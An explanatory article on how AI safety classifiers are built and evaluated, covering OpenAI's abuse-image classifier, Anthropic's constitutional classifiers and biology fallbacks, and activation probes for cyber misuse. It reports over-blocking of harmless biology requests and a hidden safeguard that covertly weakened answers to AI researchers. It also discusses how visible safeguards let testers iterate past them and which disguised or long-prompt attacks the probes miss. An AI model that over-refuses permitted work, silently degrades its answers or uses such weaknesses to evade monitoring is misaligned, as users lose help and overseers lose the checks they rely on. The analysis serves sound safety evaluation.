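Images can still be related after copies are removed. Two photographs taken minutes apart can have different hashes but show the same room and come from the same camera. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a classifier that has learned to recognise the room will pass the test, just as the pneumonia detector passed by recognising the hospital. To prevent this, a developer has to keep all images from one case in the same set, which requires records of which images belong together. Organisations that handle the original cases are more likely to have these records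 than a company that receives only the pictures.

Choosing which version to launch can also inflate a test score. When a developer trains ten versions and keeps the one that scores best on the test set, part of its lead is probably luck. To measure how much, the developer needs images that weren't used to make the choice, such as new uploads.

### Which children the classifier misses

The model card reports results for photographs and for AI-generated images, broken down by estimated age, race and sex. The largest published gap is between racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

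The classifier missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black and between 9.7% and 15.5% of the others, so its false negative rate was two and a half to four times as high for images tagged as Black. Overall recall could easily have hidden this difference. If a tenth of the test images had the tag and recall on the rest was 87%, overall recall would be about 84%.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap unless the group was very small. Even with only 100 independent images, a result of 61.3% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 71%, still well below the next group's result. But if those 100 images came from five cases, they would count as far fewer than 100 independent trials, and one unusual case could account for much of the gap.

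Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. The training data might contain too few such cases, or the images might differ in lighting or quality. The tags make the cause harder to identify because, as the researchers point out, US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. If the classifier has trouble with darker skin in dim light, a breakdown by skin tone and lighting would show it more clearly than one by race.

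The quickest remedy would be to lower the threshold for every image, which would catch more abuse in all groups but send more harmless pictures to reviewers. Lowering it for one group alone would require estimating the race of everyone in an uploaded photograph, and any error in that estimate would lead to the wrong threshold. More training examples would avoid both problems, but OpenAI can't collect them itself. The gap could also widen over time, because images that classifiers miss generate fewer reports and so fewer examples for the next round of training.

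The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. A platform could run it on single frames from a video, but the error rates for still images would not apply to the video. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per frame, a harmless video of 1,000 independent frames would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower, but nobody can tell how much lower without testing.

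### Precision on live uploads

OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on pictures people had uploaded to ChatGPT, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). The company estimated that the new classifier would find roughly the same number of abusive images with 48% fewer flags, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be right.

The increase in precision follows from the other two figures. For every 100 images the old tool flagged, the new one flags 52. If both sets contain the same number of abusive images, precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or 1.92.

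These figures leave the actual precision open. It depends on how accurate the old tool was, as these examples show for every 100 images that tool flagged:

| Old precision | New precision | Harmless images flagged, old tool | Harmless images flagged, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 99 | 51 |
| 10% | 19% | 90 | 42 |
| 40% | 77% | 60 | 12 |

The old precision can't have been above 52%, because the new one would then exceed 100%. At any lower value, the new classifier removes at least 48% of the false alarms, which is a real improvement for reviewers. It won't reduce their exposure to abuse images, though, because the number of those stays about the same.

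Reviewers measure precision on live traffic by checking the flagged images, or a random sample of them, and counting how many contain abuse. This avoids the inflated precision of held-out test sets. According to ROOST, the model card explains this difference. But the live figure depends on the reviewers' judgement, so two teams with different standards for people whose age is unclear would report different precision for the same flags.

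Recall is much harder to measure this way. OpenAI has said that its internal experts review potential abuse only when a classifier flags it, which limits intrusion on users' privacy but means that reviewers don't see what the classifiers missed. "Roughly the same number" therefore compares the new classifier only with the old one. If the old one caught half of the abusive uploads, the new one also catches about half.

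Running an old and a new classifier on the same traffic can give a rough estimate of how many abusive images both miss. For example, if each finds 100 abusive images and 80 of these are the same, the new classifier has caught 80% of what the old one found. If their mistakes are unrelated, the new classifier's recall on all abusive uploads is also about 80%, so there are about 125 such images in total. Together the classifiers found 120, so both missed about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from the number of marked animals in a second catch. But classifiers trained on similar cases probably miss many of the same images, which would make the true recall lower than the estimate.

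### Why the partners' results differ

Three companies tested the classifier before its release and reported different kinds of results, according to Newsroom America. At fal, which hosts image and video generators for developers, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a content moderation firm, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

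SafetyKit's 90% is a recall figure for one type of image and does not measure false alarms. The 72% from fal is a precision figure, but only for flags above a high threshold. Raising the threshold usually improves precision by discarding doubtful cases, including some real ones, so fal's precision would probably be lower if it counted all flags at a lower threshold.

The figure from invideo AI measures what the company did after a flag, so one in four is at best a rough guide to precision. A moderator might confirm a flagged image and still not ban the user, for example if the user was a victim asking for help. A moderator could also ban a user for something else found in the account.

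Even if both companies had counted confirmed images at the same threshold, their results could differ because abuse is more common on one service than on the other. The precision formula can be rewritten in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × (r / f)

A precision of 72% means the odds that a flag is correct are 2.57 to 1, and a precision of 25% means they are 0.33 to 1. If recall and the false positive rate were the same at both companies, a base rate about eight times higher at the company with 72% precision would explain the whole difference.

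Other safeguards also change the base rate. If a platform first removes known images by hash matching, the classifier receives fewer abusive images among the same number of harmless ones. Its measured precision falls, although the platform has become safer. A platform that skipped hash matching could report higher precision for the same classifier because its count would include known images that hash matching would have removed.

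### Why people review the flags

Access to the classifier requires human review and reporting. ROOST's moderation tool, Coop, provides review queues, appeals and a connection to NCMEC's reporting system, so small companies don't have to build their own.

Low precision is tolerable when a person reviews each flagged image, because a false alarm then takes a few minutes of their time. Let p be the probability that a flagged image is abusive, B the benefit of finding an abusive image, and c the value of the time one review takes. Reviewing the flag is worthwhile when pB > c, or equivalently when p > c/B. If finding one abusive image is worth 100 reviews, a flag is worth reviewing when p is above 1%.

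For automatic punishment, H, the harm of punishing an innocent person, replaces c. The expected benefit, pB, must exceed the expected harm, (1 − p)H, so p has to be above H/(B + H). If a wrongful ban and police report do four times as much harm as finding an abusive image does good, the minimum is 80%. The high-confidence flags at fal would be below 80% on average, and those closest to the threshold would probably be even lower. The ratio of four is invented, but any plausible value puts the minimum far above 1%.

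Milder actions need less evidence. OpenAI is also adding warnings to ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find abuse material and direct people to help. When it issues a warning, the company also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

If a flag is wrong, a temporary pause does less damage than a permanent ban, so it makes sense to increase the penalty gradually. But a second flag may add little evidence if the same innocent activity caused both. A social worker who triggers a warning while drafting case notes could easily trigger another the next day. Someone should therefore read the conversations before the company closes the account, however many flags it has.

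### The case for publishing the results

Model cards have been common elsewhere in the AI industry since Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed them in 2019, but in April 2026 no abuse-image classifier had one. In their child safety article that month, seven months before OpenAI's release, François, Mitchell and colleagues called for model cards for these classifiers. They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. Products from Google and the nonprofit Thorn accounted for most of the use that platforms had disclosed. With so few sellers, customers had little power to demand test results.

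François and colleagues argue, mainly on practical grounds, that a safety team needs to know a classifier's error rates to choose a sensible threshold and decide how many reviewers to hire. Without that information, some teams give up on the tools. Knowing where a classifier is weak also lets a team send more of the kinds of images it handles poorly to human reviewers. François and colleagues also say that a lack of technical transparency has halted a number of child safety programmes in the EU.

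One objection to publishing a classifier's weaknesses is that it helps offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that computer security experts advise against relying on secrecy and recommend several layers of defence instead. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can often fix a known flaw in days, while collecting the examples to fill a gap in a classifier's training data may take years. Still, an offender cannot work out from a recall figure for a large group of images whether a particular picture will go undetected, and safety teams can use the figure straight away.

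The other objection is that no standard test exists, so the first company to publish would look bad beside competitors that disclosed nothing. François and colleagues answer that imperfect results are better than none. OpenAI's card is a fair test of that advice, since the racial gap it disclosed drew criticism within days. Rodriguez and colleagues credited the company for disclosing the gap and praised the detail on the trade-off between precision and recall. They are not entirely independent, because Camille François, who co-wrote both articles, is president of ROOST, which helped launch the classifier.

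Most of what they still find missing is outside OpenAI's control. Other developers publish no comparable results, so nobody can tell whether 61.3% is unusually bad or typical. A classifier trained on the UK's police database of abuse images could have a different pattern of errors. The field has no agreed definitions or measures, and OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests in its own card. Rebecca Portnoff, ROOST's first scientific fellow, is leading its new research on the accuracy of such tools.

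François and colleagues propose closed evaluation servers for such tests. An organisation that may lawfully hold the images, such as NCMEC, would keep a verified test set. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive error rates for each type of image and each group of children, without seeing the images. The server would have to limit how often a developer could submit, because one who tried hundreds of versions could use the scores to fit a classifier to the hidden images. Since the test images would still come from known cases, each platform would also need to measure precision on its own uploads.

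## Biology classifiers trained from written rules, which switch the user to a weaker model

Anthropic trains its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons without real examples of the danger, whereas OpenAI needed an archive of past cases to train its image classifier. Anthropic's staff write rules for what is dangerous and what is allowed, and a language model turns the rules into training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the method. Anthropic later used the same approach for Claude Fable 5, where a flag sends the user's request to a weaker model.

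### From rules to examples

The rules make up the classifier constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the part on harmful content covers the stages of making and using a weapon, such as acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. The part on harmless content is much longer and includes ordinary chemistry, such as how soap is made, and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry, such as workout plans and film reviews.

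The harmless half also lists counterfeiting money, phishing and planning a school shooting. These requests are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, so other safeguards should handle them. Without such examples, the classifier could learn to flag wrongdoing in general. Sharma and colleagues removed each group of harmless rules in turn, and performance fell every time.

The researchers generated examples with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It wrote questions for each category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed any refusals, since refusals labelled as dangerous would teach the classifier to treat them as dangerous. The researchers then varied the examples, for instance by paraphrasing or translating them, without changing their meaning or label. They also added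 ordinary harmless text from contractors, so they did not need customers' conversations for training.

### Training the two classifiers

The 2025 system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier reads the user's whole message and predicts whether it is harmful. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

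The output classifier is harder to train because each label applies to a complete reply, but the classifier has to judge unfinished ones. Sharma and colleagues penalised it for wrong predictions at every position. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for its scores at successive tokens. The prediction that counted at position t was:

(1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s₁, …, s_t)

The weight ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so each score counted separately at the start and only the highest score so far counted by the end. Training on the maximum matches real use, because a single high score stops a reply and later low scores can't restart it. But it can make training unstable by correcting only the highest-scoring position, so the researchers introduced it gradually.

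They built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They started from a copy of Haiku without safety training, because safety-trained copies made worse classifiers. This is probably because safety training already teaches a model a broader rule about harm. The model may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, for example, which makes a narrower rule harder to learn.

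The researchers then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks without exceeding set limits on false alarms. For example, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

Because of these limits, better rules for harmless content also made the classifiers better at catching attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples generated from these rules improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, compared with training on only the harmful examples and the general pool of harmless text. Suppose a classifier gives chemistry homework scores of up to 0.7. The threshold must then be above 0.7 to avoid blocking students, so a disguised dangerous request that scores 0.6 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the homework scores to 0.3, the threshold can drop to 0.4,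 and the classifier catches the dangerous request, which still scores 0.6.

### False alarms for ordinary users and for chemists

To measure the effect on ordinary users, Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude's website and app. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that count is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Nearly all of the increase came from processing users' inputs, which averaged about 19,300 tokens, while replies averaged about 600. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as the classifier with no extra training, cost more and refused more harmless conversations.

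In tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of attacks of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without them. A 2026 successor was even harder for human testers to get past.

An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of all traffic, far too much for a public product. It used a broader constitution that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the improved method, classifiers trained on that constitution refused about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues credit a much larger set of rules describing harmless content, but they also reset the thresholds and varied the examples more, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the rules alone. In early experiments, they also reduced false alarms by finding harmless topics that a classifier kept refusing, adding them to the rules and retraining it.

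Among people who ask about chemistry, the rate is much higher than the average of 0.38 points. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. On harmless exam questions, the false positive rate was 1.5% for chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% for those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Harder harmless questions are more like those a weapons maker might ask, and a small model may lack the chemistry knowledge to distinguish them. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, which supports that explanation. But larger classifiers also cost more to run on every message.

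### Judging the whole exchange, in two stages

A classifier that sees only the reply can miss a harmful answer whose meaning depends on the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. They did this without a new training method, by keeping an ordinary input classifier running while the main model wrote its reply. This used about 50% more compute than the older design, in which a smaller model checked the replies.

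A two-stage cascade offset the added computation. Anthropic also uses this arrangement for nuclear conversations, but here the second stage decides whether to refuse. A false alarm in the first stage only uses some extra computation, so that stage can have a low threshold. In the first version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. In the production version, the first stage is an activation probe, which reuses numbers the main model has already computed and so adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the final decision combines the scores from both stages.

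Comparing classifiers is only fair if they raise false alarms at similar rates. The researchers used WildChat for this as well. They set the threshold of each full-strength classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations on its own. Cunningham and colleagues also measured how often each complete system would refuse requests from Claude's own users:

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Share of real requests refused |
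|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The older design and the exchange classifier both had a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, but on Claude's traffic their rates were 0.073% and 0.038%. Thresholds chosen on another company's chat logs therefore gave refusal rates within a factor of three of those on Claude's traffic. That is close enough to compare designs, but an operator that must stay under a precise limit would have to measure the rate on its own traffic.

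Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the new design accounts for little of that difference. When they built and calibrated the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073%. The new design more clearly reduces compute, by over 96%.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment that began in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real requests without blocking any. That is 500 refusals per million requests. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous, the same hypothetical rate as in the nuclear example, at most ten of those 500 refusals would be correct.

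The researchers also found that training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve it. Sharma and colleagues had found that full language-model classifiers kept improving as their training set grew. A probe is a much simpler model, so it probably learns less from each additional example. The extra examples also came from the same rules and generator, so they may have added few new kinds of request. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that examples closer to real traffic, or written to show where the boundary lies, could improve future classifiers.

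### Fable 5 launches with most biology blocked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much broader biology classifier. Until then, its classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said at launch that it was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, its models, with no training for the task, beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

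Biology and chemistry questions therefore mostly went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, in a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. The company estimated that fewer than 5% of sessions would include a fallback triggered by the classifiers for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from the shadow deployment, because a session may contain dozens of requests and counts if even one is flagged.

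An average over all users is also a poor measure of what happens to those who ask about biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke, and that even after Anthropic loosened the rules, one observer quipped that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Other users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task.

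Fable 5 was also unavailable for part of June, after someone found a way around its safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier against that technique, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The broad biology restrictions stayed in place for another five weeks.

### The August rewrite

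The new biology rules that Anthropic announced on 7 August, mentioned earlier as an example of concept shift, describe harmless uses in detail. When Anthropic tested the retrained classifier, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

The drop in total fallbacks varied between products because it depended on what share of them had involved biology. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks removes 68% of the total if biology causes 80% of a product's fallbacks, but only 8.5% if biology causes 10%. Someone using the chat app to understand a blood test would have noticed a large change. Programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would have noticed little change because they presumably set off the cybersecurity classifier much more often than the biology one.

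The 85% figure also shows how broad the first classifier was. If both versions processed the same requests, the new one lets through at least 85% of the biology requests that the old one diverted, so those diversions were unnecessary under the new rules.

A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the result differently, as 85% fewer flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions match only if nearly all the original fallbacks were for such requests. If a tenth had come from professional research that the new rules still block, the other 90% would have had to fall by about 94% for the total to fall by 85%. Both descriptions suggest a large improvement for the general public, but neither gives the number of harmless biology requests Anthropic tested or the new classifier's error rate, the share of those requests it still flags.

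### The safety margin

Anthropic explained the change with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Dual-use requests, which could serve either medicine or a weapon, fall in between. The classifier blocks everything on the harmful side of a boundary, which Anthropic deliberately places among the harmless requests. The safety margin is the range between this boundary and the first dual-use requests, where the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless.

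A margin is needed because a classifier's scores are imprecise. Suppose the mildest dual-use requests score 0.6 on average, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 would miss half of them, while 0.5 would catch 84% and 0.4 nearly 98%. Each lower threshold would also block the harmless requests that score between it and the previous one.

Anthropic could reduce those false alarms by training a more precise classifier, or by keeping the old one, raising the threshold and accepting more misses. If the more precise classifier had a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 would catch the same 98% with a margin half as wide. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which describes the first method. But either method would reduce the number of fallbacks, so the 85% figure fits both.

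Recall figures from before and after the rewrite would settle the question, but Anthropic's announcement does not include them. The company says only that it checked the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Anthropic could publish test results without revealing any dangerous prompts. By the rule of three, 300 varied prompts without a miss would support a claim of at least 99% recall on prompts of that kind. The test set would need many requests near the boundary to be informative, because obviously dangerous prompts would trigger almost any version of the classifier.

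The size of the margin is separate from the scope, which is what Anthropic intends to block. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity classifier because the model had become better at cyberattacks. Yet Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the classifier per session than with Fable 5. This was partly because Anthropic had narrowed the scope to allow searching for software vulnerabilities, though not writing code that exploits them.

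Scope also determines what counts as a false positive. If a vaccine researcher asks a legitimate question about growing a virus, switching them to the weaker model is a correct flag under the rules, because Anthropic intends to block such questions. Anthropic's false positive rate for biology can therefore be low even when the classifier blocks many harmless professionals.

### What Fable blocks now

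The August rules still apply in outline to Fable 5, 5.1 and the newer 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a large fraction of dual-use biology questions still trigger a fallback, including questions about virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic does not recommend the models for professional biology research. What happens after a flag depends on the subject:

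| Subject of the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Opus 5 answers |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no fallback |

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic developed this access with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's latest model for such work is also open only to vetted organisations.

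Verification supplies information that no text classifier can get from the request. A vaccine developer and a weapons maker may ask the same question, and more training data would not help a classifier tell them apart. Anthropic can check where someone works and what they are working on, but this takes time for each applicant and leaves out students and independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.

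### What a wrong override costs

The weighing of benefit against harm that applied to automatic bans for abuse images also applies here. Let p be the probability that a flagged request is dangerous, L the harm prevented by stopping a dangerous request, and h the cost to the user of stopping a harmless one. The override is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) / p < L / h

The left side is the number of harmless requests the system stops for each dangerous one. A smaller h raises the limit in proportion.

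A user switched to a weaker model by a false alarm loses only the difference between the two models' answers, plus some annoyance, whereas a refusal would deny them the whole answer. As an invented example, suppose a refusal is justified at up to 1,000 false alarms per dangerous request. If the weaker model provides 90% of the value, h falls to a tenth, and a fallback could be justified at up to 10,000. A fallback also prevents less harm, because the weaker model still answers the dangerous user. If that user gets a fifth of the help Fable 5 would have given, L falls by a fifth and the limit drops to 8,000. A fallback can therefore be justified with far more false alarms than a refusal, provided that the weaker model is of little use for building a weapon.

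Benchmark results from Vals AI, a testing company, roughly show how much users gain from a fallback compared with a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions. The overall score across Vals AI's tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the other questions set off the safeguards.

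Exam questions may understate how much a fallback lowers performance, since Opus 4.8 can answer most of them. On Agents' Last Exam, which has longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. These were different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect their difficulty. Still, users choose the strongest model for work that weaker ones do badly, and a fallback lowers the quality of that work the most.

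A product's design can also affect how much the same fallback disrupts the user. Anthropic's apps notify the user that the model has changed, but the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The safeguards also check files, search results and saved memories, so a user can lose access to Fable because of text that someone else wrote.

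Developers who build on Claude through its API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Without one, a flagged request stops, and one wrong flag can halt a long automated task. The classifier's error rate is the same in the API and the chat app, but a refusal disrupts a developer without a fallback more, so a threshold that suits the chat app may be too strict for automated work.

A wrong flag can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model starts to reply, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. Anthropic says biology has one of the lowest false positive rates of any category, which makes the charge easier to defend. But that rate excludes legitimate questions from professionals that Anthropic blocks on purpose, and Anthropic also charges for those.

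### Was it right to launch broad?

Anthropic's main argument for the broad launch is that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never ask about biology. It judged that frustrating some users for a while was better than risking a biological attack.

A broad launch also makes mistakes easier to find, because false alarms are much more noticeable than misses. Anthropic keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days in most cases, partly to identify false positives. It can therefore start with a broad classifier and learn from users which harmless topics the rules should allow, which is much better than starting with a narrow one and waiting to discover which dangerous topics the rules missed.

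Critics can reply that many of these mistakes were predictable without live traffic, since people were bound to ask about symptoms and lab results. Sharma and colleagues had shown well over a year earlier that detailed rules about what is harmless reduce false alarms, and the rewrite took Anthropic only several weeks, so it could have allowed the most obvious health questions from the start. The mistakes also heavily affected the field where Anthropic itself sees the greatest potential for AI to do good, and doctors who needed Fable's help in June gained little from programmers being able to use it.

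A broad classifier is easiest to justify when a model must be released quickly and the restriction is temporary. The restriction on everyday health questions lasted about two months. The one on professional biology remains in place, and few people have received verified access so far. Since the need for a quick launch has passed, Anthropic now has to justify that restriction by the danger of the requests themselves.

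### Hidden and visible safeguards

At launch, Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. It disclosed in the model's system card that the system would recognise such requests and make its help less effective without notifying the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes the outcry that followed. Within days, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as biology requests already did.

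According to Anthropic, whether users can see a safeguard operating affects how narrowly it can be targeted. When the fallback is visible, anyone testing the safeguard can see whether an attempt succeeded and keep adjusting their requests until one gets through. The classifier therefore has to withstand repeated attempts, which takes time to develop or requires a wider margin in the meantime. Because testers can't see when a hidden safeguard has acted, Anthropic said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives.

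But each of those false positives does more damage. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question or use another model. Without a notice, they may trust a deliberately weakened answer and build on it, or conclude that a good idea doesn't work. The h in the formula above could then be larger than for an outright refusal, which doesn't mislead anyone. Affected users also wouldn't know to complain, so Anthropic would lose the reports that help it correct its classifiers, and outsiders couldn't check its claim that false positives were rare.

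Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction entirely. Anthropic kept it, and now says it covers a narrow set of tasks, such as infrastructure for training models across many machines and the design of specialised AI chips. By September, the company listed it with biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Going by that ranking, making the safeguard visible did not force Anthropic to accept a high false positive rate for long, although the company has not published the rates.

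## Cyber misuse classifiers that read a model's internal activations

Anthropic's two-stage biology system uses an activation probe mainly to choose which exchanges a larger classifier should check. Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, which develops the language model Beam, have tried to make probes accurate enough to do most of the detecting. Their probes look for cyber misuse, meaning requests for help with attacking computer systems.

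*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) notes that cyber misuse is hard to detect because harmful requests look much like valuable ones from people defending their systems, and somewhat like ordinary programming. For example, a student may ask how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. The study's findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Anthropic also uses probes to detect cyber misuse, and expanded them to cover new warning signs after analysing how attackers had used Claude.

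### From activations to a score

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises the list in every layer. These numbers are the model's activations. Write x_j for the list at token j in one chosen layer, often near the middle of the model. The simplest probe has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as a dot product:

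score of token j = w · x_j

To find the weights, developers run labelled prompts through the model, save the activations and adjust w until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. The language model doesn't change. The method works only if the activations already contain information about whether a prompt is harmful, which is plausible because the model has to represent what a prompt is about to answer it.

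A probe needs little computation because it reuses activations the main model has already computed, whereas a separate language model would have to process the whole conversation again. Beam's list of activations has 5,120 numbers, so a linear probe needs 5,120 multiplications per token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate probe for Beam that needs about 690,000 operations per token. Beam uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, or roughly 46 billion operations at the usual estimate of two per parameter. The more elaborate probe adds about one operation for every 67,000 that Beam performs.

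A long prompt has thousands of token scores, which the probe has to pool into one. A mean probe averages them. An attention probe takes a weighted average, in which a second learned list, q, determines how much each token counts:

pooled score = Σ exp(q · x_j) × (w · x_j) / Σ exp(q · x_j)

A windowed probe averages the scores within each short run of neighbouring tokens, such as ten, and takes the highest average. The attention and windowed probes that Kramár and colleagues tested pass the activations through a small neural network before pooling the results.

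### A harmful passage in a long prompt

Suppose a prompt contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens and 99,950 tokens of harmless code. Each harmful token scores 4, each harmless token scores −2, and the operator flags any prompt that scores above 0. The attention probe gives a harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The table compares this prompt with a shorter one that contains the same passage and only ten harmless tokens.

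| Pooling | Score of the 60-token prompt | Score of the 100,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 3.9 | −1.9 |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 4.0 | 4.0 |

All three probes flag the short prompt, so a test on short prompts would show no important difference between them. On the long prompt, the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful passage in both the mean and the attention score. The mean drops to the threshold at 100 harmless tokens, and the attention score at 2,000. The maximum doesn't fall, because at least one window still contains only harmful tokens.

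Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring window makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If a harmless ten-token window has a one in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at 1,000 tokens and a 59% chance at 900,000 tokens. A threshold that suits short prompts can therefore be far too low for long ones.

### Google DeepMind's tests on unfamiliar prompts

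Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on only 3,175 examples, all short prompts except for 41 multi-turn conversations. They tested the probes on kinds of input that were rare or missing in training. Some tests used long prompts containing whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other tests used conversations that gradually became malicious, and attack requests that a language model had rewritten to disguise their purpose.

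The researchers had to discard 1,711 of their 2,147 long attack prompts because they were built around requests that were also in the short training data. A probe could have recognised those requests from training, which would have made the test unfair.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
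| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Windowed attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a written question | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

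The mean and attention probes failed on long attacks, as expected from the toy example. Training the attention probe on long prompts nearly eliminated the misses but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Most of the difficulty was in handling the data. The activations for a single million-token prompt take up about 10 gigabytes, assuming 5,120 numbers per token, as in Beam, and two bytes per number. The training system therefore had to keep moving data in and out of the processors' memory.

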